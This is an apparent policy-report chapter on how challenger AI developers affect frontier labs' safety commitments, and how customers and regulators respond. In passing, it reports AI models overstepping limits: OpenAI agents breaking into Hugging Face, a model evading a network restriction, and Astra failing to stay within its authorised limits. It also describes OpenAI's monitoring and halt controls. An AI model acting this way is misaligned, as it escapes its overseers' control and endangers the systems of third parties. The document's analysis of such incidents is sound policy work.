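Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. Its score improved, though its old score would also have put it fourth, because the companies just above it in the previous edition fell below that score. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed account of how people might misuse its models, more internal and outside tests, and rewards for finding faults that could contribute to a catastrophe.

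They also found that Meta had weakened its promise to pause development and that its framework gave the board no power over releases. Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Because Meta updated its framework as American and European deadlines approached, we can't tell how much of the improvement was voluntary.

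In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). If safety was the reason, the delay supports the race-to-the-top argument. But companies delay models for many reasons, and safety makes them look better than most of the others. Meta delayed an earlier flagship, Behemoth, because engineers struggled to improve it enough, according to Fortune (2025). Bugs and a lack of infrastructure repeatedly delayed programmers' access to another model, Muse Spark, according to Open Source For You.

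Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes the model's April launch as a test of Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar spending on AI. Meta also changed how it releases models by keeping Muse Spark's weights private, reportedly to earn money as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If so, a commercial decision made stronger safeguards possible.

Meta still releases smaller models openly. In August it launched Muse Glimmer, a family designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from checks and balances, not from restricting access. If one AI can hack computer systems, he would give everyone an AI that can protect those systems. He also criticises companies that train more advanced models without releasing them (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models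 is ‘quite dangerous’*).

This is a disagreement about what makes people safer, so it would be wrong to call every open release corner-cutting. The argument for open release is more convincing for software, which defenders can patch, than for pathogens, because nobody can protect a population against a new disease in a few days. It also seems hard to reconcile with Meta's own delay, unless Zuckerberg objects only to long delays.

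### Why DeepSeek and Z.ai disclose different amounts

DeepSeek and Z.ai have similar open-weight businesses and are subject to the same Chinese rules, but only Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute's reviewers found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers. They also found that it had built some safety research into its products and had some means of responding to incidents and limiting threats from models used inside the company. They listed no comparable progress for DeepSeek.

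Chinese law and open release therefore can't explain the difference between Z.ai and DeepSeek. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, so it may care more than DeepSeek does about its reputation among foreign governments and researchers. That would explain why it answers surveys, but not why it still hasn't published the framework it promised.

Neither company has offered a detailed plan for extreme risks. The institute's reviewers criticised both for deferring entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". China's national rules still largely leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, though a company could reasonably argue that governments should make that decision.

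DeepSeek has also followed some safety practices despite its silence. When Barak criticised xAI in 2025, he named DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish system cards, so DeepSeek was then ahead of xAI on disclosure. He added that R1 was easy to jailbreak but at least sometimes needed a jailbreak.

### Can other challengers copy Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders wanted to work on safety before they had a product to sell, so competition didn't make them careful, but the market did allow a careful company to survive and grow. Anthropic now leads five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index, although it has loosened some of its promises.

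Several of Anthropic's early advantages are harder to get now. It started before ChatGPT made investors and customers impatient, and the cost of reaching the frontier has risen steeply since. Its founders could recruit researchers who cared about safety and had few other places to go. A new company would have to persuade those researchers to leave Anthropic or the safety team of another leading company.

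The number of companies that can sell themselves as the safe choice is also limited. Suppose, as an invented example, that customers who care about safety are worth $10 billion a year, and that earning their trust costs each company $4 billion. A single company would make $6 billion. Two companies sharing the customers equally would make $1 billion each. Three would all lose money, so the third would do better to look for different customers.

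xAI seems to have done that. It advertises a model that refuses little and never switches users to a weaker one, which will appeal to people whom Anthropic's filters annoy. Meta offers models that customers can run on their own computers. If challengers compete by being different from the leaders, one company's success at selling safety may encourage the next to sell freedom from restrictions.

The market for safety could grow, however, after a serious accident or as more businesses give AI agents access to their email and bank accounts. Reflection may expect this, since it published third-party tests of how well its first model resists hijacking. But those businesses would be paying for resistance to hijacking, not for refusals to help strangers make pathogens.

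## Whether leaders raise or lower their standards in response

A challenger that ignores a safety norm does more damage if the leaders drop the norm too. In the race models, a close follower can make a leader less careful, and all three leaders have made some of their precautions depend on what other developers do. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training, held back models and asked for stricter laws. None of this proves that challengers have much influence, because the leaders also compete with each other and have had incidents of their own.

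### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals release similar models without them. The reasoning is that a safeguard does little good if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked at the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 in a GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had a competitor clause or wording that could work as one.

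Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. In October 2024 the company broadened the clause to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic loosened its own safeguards in response, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

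OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had no such clause, but the company added one to the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in a dangerous area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if it

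- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change,
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and
- shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but the third requires little. If a rival's safeguards stopped 10 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet that condition by stopping 11 percent. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that one.

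Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had no such clause either. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but the newer version still lets it lower the security around a model if the model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The passages Williams and colleagues reproduce contain no promise to announce such a change or to stay safer than its rivals.

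The other three companies include the comparison in their definitions of danger. Meta counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe wouldn't occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon makes a similar comparison with public research and tools. Under such definitions, a challenger's release can make another company's model count as less dangerous even if no one has relaxed a safeguard.

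Open-weight challengers are especially likely to trigger Google DeepMind's clause, because weights that anyone can download are unprotected against theft. If such a model matched the company's best one, Google DeepMind could argue that guarding its own weights achieved little. The EU's code of practice also seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding on security. But the clause doesn't apply while the challenger is well behind, because Google DeepMind's model is then meaningfully different.

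Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably compare the risks of their own models with those of a competitor's. In May 2025 Anthropic wasn't sure whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and it knows much less about a competitor's model. The competitor may also keep some safeguards secret. Even a correct comparison wouldn't show that relaxing a safeguard is harmless, because criminals may not know about the riskier model, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining two models.

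Other dangers grow with every careless developer. A chatbot that gives bad health advice harms more people if more people use it. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. Small increases can also add up unnoticed. Ten decisions that each raise the total risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent.

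A company that relaxes a safeguard may also face more legal liability, because it can't easily claim it didn't foresee a harm it had once guarded against. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The brief describes no case of a company using its clause. OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause, and its long statement on safeguards in August 2026 announced only stricter ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the clause. Google DeepMind could have lowered its security without outsiders noticing. The clauses show that leaders want permission to respond to careless rivals, but they aren't evidence that any leader has done so.

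### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's policy rewrite of 24 February 2026 went further than a competitor clause because it withdrew promises without requiring a rival to act first. The old policy required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place before its models reached the next level. The table compares the two policies, based on GovAI's account.

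| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Explain how risks remain acceptable once a model could replace a junior researcher | Higher threshold: a model that fits two years of past AI progress into one |
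| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A "roadmap" of specific goals that aren't binding |

Anthropic lowered the starting point for its future safeguards but didn't lower any safeguard it already had. It used to promise a high level of protection, which it could reduce if rivals had lower standards. Now it promises a lower level and will go higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

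The new policy also contains the opposite of a competitor clause. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This supports a race to the top, but it has the same weakness as competitor clauses, because companies often can't see each other's safeguards.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the total risk depends on what every frontier developer does. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards and others didn't, less responsible developers would take the lead and set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could force it to stop.

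Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on this second problem. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could protect the models from state hackers in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models' use so severely that it would be almost like a pause. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds. He doesn't think they made unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want the pressure to continue.

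Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. A developer that paused on evidence as ambiguous as Anthropic's biology results might look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to hire and raise money. He argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see the pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma.

He thinks an ambitious but achievable goal works better. He believes Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks came from such a goal, because a public promise got many departments to cooperate on the filters. He expects the fear of embarrassment to bring about similar cooperation on the roadmap. He also hopes other companies will compete on the quality of their risk reports.

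Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because it would have required a real sacrifice. A report in which Anthropic admits a serious danger and then justifies the release won't have the same effect. They add that Anthropic could have replaced the pledge with promises that demanded little of it, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models. Anthropic currently sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress.

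On balance, they preferred the new policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. That is a reasonable view if the choice was between honesty and pretence. But it doesn't address the critics' complaint that Anthropic had let people believe the old pledge was binding, which makes its new promises harder to trust.

Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, partly because a new model might have reached the top danger level in the company's framework. The pause was far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind, so his argument about state hackers still holds. But it suggests that a written threshold can slow a leader down, at least briefly.

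### How OpenAI's rules changed

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was stricter in some respects and looser in others. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced stronger requirements for showing that it had reduced a risk enough. It also began publishing reports on how well its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, welcomes the new attention to models that misbehave while the company uses them internally, but criticizes the framework for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

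According to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are right, the shorter reviews actually lowered standards, unlike the competitor clause OpenAI introduced at about the same time.

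The next big changes came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might be a critical hacking risk. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

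OpenAI said the stricter rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now isolates programs that run code written by a model, and checks the activity of its most capable models during training and testing. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

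OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's new practices, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement framework.

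One of those practices is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next step. OpenAI admits that this practice slows releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November statement. The article also reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network restriction on 20 September. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

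That same month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a product already scheduled for release is stronger evidence of a raised standard than any framework.

Other reports suggest that OpenAI cut back on safety that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says that senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and hacking while the company prepared to go public. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Spreading the work across teams could leave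 nobody responsible for the whole risk, though it might not weaken the work itself.

### Restricted releases and Anthropic's delay

Both companies have also limited who can use their most capable models. OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level, and required stronger safeguards for its release. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios.

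Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company usually loses less by restricting a release than by cancelling it, because selected customers may still pay for the model and the company can use it internally. Restricting the release also gives defenders time to fix software before criminals have the same tool.

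In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Musk, whose company is a challenger, posted that "Dario is right".

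OpenAI had begun to carry out its pledge by 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI's rules for them cover secure workspaces, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is a clear example of one company copying another's safety practice, in only two months.

Two weeks later Amodei published a second part. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it revealed Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the time would go mainly into protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six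 Weeks*.

He called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. On those figures, the delay used up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, and could have used up most of a lead over OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, except for safety work. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan.

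Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when the work is good enough. In October, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But Anthropic released new models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

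People also disagree about whether Anthropic's example is good enough to follow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that the safety standard it sets is "still woefully inadequate". He notes that a company can set a good example from second place. That would be better for the world if it worked, but customers and recruits might take less notice of a company that had fallen behind.

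Google has shown fewer signs of slowing down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Whatever the challengers do, it is harder for two leaders to keep holding back if the third does not slow down.

### Calls for binding rules

The leaders have also asked governments to restrict them. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and let an agency extend the wait. GovAI had complained in the spring that Anthropic wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation, given its belief that no company could solve the problem alone. Amodei's proposal largely addresses that complaint.

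Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks such rules would protect incumbents. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and then use them to keep others out. He also complains that Amodei does not consider how to control the regulators who would hold this power.

The objection is strongest for rules with a fixed cost. A required audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue and 2 percent from one with $500 million. A challenger might also have to reveal its plans to officials who have worked with the leaders for years. Exempting small companies, as California does, reduces the problem but also exempts a small developer with a dangerous model.

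If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days applied only to companies at the frontier, it would hurt leaders more than followers, because challengers could use the time to catch up. If it applied to everyone, it could help preserve the companies' current ranking. Either way, a company's wish to hamper its competitors doesn't prove that a rule is bad, since airlines with good maintenance also gain when inspectors ground careless ones.

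### Did challengers cause these changes?

If challengers were causing leaders to change their standards, we would expect leaders to cite them and to act soon after a challenger did something. The table lists whom each company cited and other possible explanations for its decision.

| Change | Effect on standards | Rival mentioned | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | Permission to lower | Any developer with weaker safeguards | Competition among leaders |
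| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Lower promises, same current safeguards | Less responsible developers, unnamed | Approaching cost of the old pledge |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Raised | None | Incidents and Astra's hacking ability |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Raised | None | Poor internal test results |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Raised | Anthropic | Incidents and the White House accord |
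| Anthropic's delay, announced November 2026 | Raised | None as the cause | Share offering and fear of theft |

The timing of the competitor clauses is weak evidence that they were a reaction to DeepSeek. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and OpenAI followed in April. But companies that had signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish frameworks by a summit in Paris that February, so many of these documents would have appeared then anyway. Anthropic had also broadened its clause three months before R1.

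Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence that challengers lower a leader's standards. Karnofsky mentioned companies "not terribly far behind the frontier", which sound like challengers, but he declined to name them, and the phrase could also cover a leader that had fallen behind. Anthropic was also responding to what such companies might do if it paused, not to anything they had just done. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and he says it was mainly a correction of design flaws. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive pause would have had good reason to make the same change even if its only rivals were OpenAI and Google.

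OpenAI's pauses have a simpler explanation, because the company attributed the August one to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But he named no company, and preparing for other developers' dangerous models is different from matching their safety standards.

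Laws, rather than pressure from competitors, explain some changes that might otherwise look like a race to the top. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's code. The framework covers harmful manipulation, a year after the company had dropped mass manipulation from its list of critical risks.

When a leader clearly followed a rival, the rival was another leader, as with the embedded assessors. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* suggests a weaker example. In October OpenAI reorganised its guidelines for model behavior around five values, which CNA compares to Anthropic's written "constitution". But CNA also connects the update to criticism after the Hugging Face attack, and the documents could be similar without OpenAI having copied Anthropic.

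Challengers may still limit how long the leaders are willing to wait. Amodei compared his six-week delay with a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese models. A two-month lead would have made the same delay much harder to defend to investors and staff. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have chosen a longer pause if no challenger had been behind it.

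## Pressure from customers, public buyers and regulators

Customers can leave a careless developer, governments can refuse to buy from it, and regulators can fine it or block its product. In 2025 and 2026, all three groups had reason to act against DeepSeek or xAI. Most of the changes they won addressed faults that were easy to see, such as where a chatbot stored its users' data or what images it made.

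### Customers and cheap models

In January 2025 DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within two weeks of the release of R1, the model behind the app's popularity, researchers had shown that jailbreaks easily defeated its safeguards. Developers still kept downloading it. CAISI reported in its comparison that September that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

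Anthropic's app reached the top of the same chart a year later, after the company had refused the Pentagon's terms. So some people seem to choose an AI company for its principles, but at least as many will choose one because it is new and free.

Businesses have more reason to check a model before they build on it, but they check for faults that would cost them money. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Airbnb can measure how often the agent mishandles refunds, but it has little reason to test whether the model would help someone misuse a pathogen.

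Buyers can also see a privacy problem, and with an open-weight model they can fix it themselves. A bank that worries about sending data to China can run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. This protects the bank's customers but doesn't make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. A challenger can therefore win over a buyer worried about privacy without doing anything about misuse.

### Government bans on DeepSeek

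The governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 were also worried mainly about data. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about its data collection. Taiwan barred public bodies from using DeepSeek for fear of leaks to China, and Australia removed it from government devices on national security grounds. New York State did the same, citing concerns about surveillance and censorship.

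DeepSeek responded differently in each country. It told the Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. In South Korea, where the privacy regulator suspended new downloads in February, DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to local law. The regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, rewrote its privacy policy and let users refuse some transfers of their data abroad. The app was back in Korean stores by the end of April.

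A regulator can change what DeepSeek does, at least when it names a particular fault and controls access to a market. But these governments weren't asking for better refusals, so their bans are unlikely to explain why DeepSeek's later models refuse direct requests more often. The bans gave the company no reason to make its models harder to jailbreak, and a ban on the app has little effect on people who download the weights.

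### Contracts for xAI and a penalty for Anthropic

The US government, one of the world's largest buyers, kept dealing with xAI despite scandals over Grok, which can limit the commercial damage such scandals do. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about a week after Grok had praised Hitler. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won contracts of the same size. In September the agency that negotiates federal purchases agreed a price of 42 cents per government organisation for 18 months of Grok. On 12 January 2026, while Grok's sexualised images were in the news worldwide, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks.

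The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its restrictions. Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models wouldn't be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. Amodei refused to drop the restrictions. xAI reportedly accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected.

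Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for criticizing the government. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defense work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic, which said it was considering a further appeal.

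The court majority's reasoning could worry any developer that builds limits into a model. The majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the contract allowed. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that what matters under the law is "what Anthropic does, not why". A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents would also have restrictions encoded into it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces restrictions honestly and openly is not a supply chain risk under the law.

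The dispute was about military uses, so it does not show that the Pentagon punishes safety in general. The department has no obvious interest in a chatbot that helps the public make pathogens. Still, the case is a discouraging example for a challenger. A $200 million contract equals 40 percent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the simplest way to protect it is to promise few restrictions. Anthropic could refuse partly because it had so many other customers.

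### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that more than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing. Most of these people were women, and about 2 percent were classified by a Google model as 18 or younger. In another count, over 24 hours in early January, Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

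xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to stop Grok's account from making images for people who didn't pay. Everyone could still make them with X's editing button or in Grok's own app. Charging may deter some abusers, because a payment makes them easier to identify. But it also turned the feature that had caused the scandal into a reason to subscribe. The people Grok harmed were mostly not the ones paying for it, so ordinary customer pressure would have worked against a fix.

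On 14 January X announced a more serious change, saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Storey, a reporter for the British radio station LBC. This change was also partial. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that it reportedly left out the Grok assistant built into X and relied partly on blocking by location. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make swimwear images of real people. In March xAI limited its image generator, Imagine, to paying subscribers, but people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

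Officials in many countries got involved, with very different powers.

| Place | What officials did in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X announced more safety measures |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools |
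| Japan | Asked X's local company for improvements on 9 January | Had no reply a week later; the law carries no penalties |
| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January | X announced its main restriction later that day |
| Britain | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January and another into X and xAI on 3 February | The investigation into X was still open in October |
| European Union | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No decision by early December |
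| France | Searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk | Musk stayed away; prosecutors said they would continue |
| Canada | Investigated under privacy law | Found in June that Grok had broken the law |

The blocks brought the quickest promises, within 5 to 22 days. An official can block a service before investigating, without having to prove anything, and the company loses users until it responds. But the three countries lifted their blocks while Grok could still make such images elsewhere, so they may have settled for too little. We also can't tell which government caused the change of 14 January. In the five days before it, two countries blocked Grok, Britain opened its investigation and the British prime minister said that banning X was possible.

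### Why the formal investigations took longer

A formal case can move slowly even when the regulator is in a hurry, as one in Britain shows. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. By 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had not issued a provisional finding. It must first collect evidence that would stand up to a challenge, and then let X respond.

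During the investigation, Ofcom found that some pornography on X was visible to accounts whose owners hadn't proved their age. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. As in South Korea, the company acted once a regulator pointed to a specific fault.

British law also had a gap. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share material with each other. X is in the last group, but a chatbot that makes an image for a single user usually isn't covered. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, only whether xAI needed age checks for pornography. It had less power over the company that built the model than over the social network that displayed its output, though both belonged to Musk. A law that took effect on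 6 February made it a crime to create such images or ask for them, which puts the legal risk on the user.

Vergnolle argues that Europe had a suitable law but X didn't apply it to Grok. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had produced three of these assessments, and none mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle wants the European Commission to say clearly that platforms can't leave a system they have built into their service out of these assessments. She doubts that new rules, such as the EU's ban on "nudification" tools that took effect in December 2026, will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce the old ones.

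The Commission has had some success with X before. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the same law. The following July it approved X's plan for correcting them (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). But American officials have been pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly, and a challenger whose home government supports it may expect more lenient treatment abroad.

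Vergnolle also cites internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month in the last quarter of that year, or nearly 28 million for each member of a team of three. xAI could have afforded a bigger team. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some of her evidence comes from undecided lawsuits against xAI, but it is hard to explain the size of the team any other way.

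The scandal is the best evidence that governments can make xAI change a product, but it also shows the limits of their influence. None of the changes xAI made in January concerned dangerous capabilities. The images were public, the victims could recognise themselves, and the material was illegal in most of the countries concerned. But if Grok helped someone plan a biological attack in a private conversation, no regulator would see it until much too late.

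### Whom the frontier laws leave out

Legislators have tried to address this problem by requiring developers to look for dangerous capabilities in advance. The American state laws apply mainly to the biggest companies. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Developers that meet only the computing threshold must still publish some information about their models and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue figure.

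The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk of serious harm, even if it releases the weights openly. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model trained with less computation if it considers the model just as capable or influential.

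Whether a model passes these thresholds is easy to estimate if its developer publishes two numbers. The usual rule is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and then by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

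That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 by the same method. The table applies the thresholds to four challengers.

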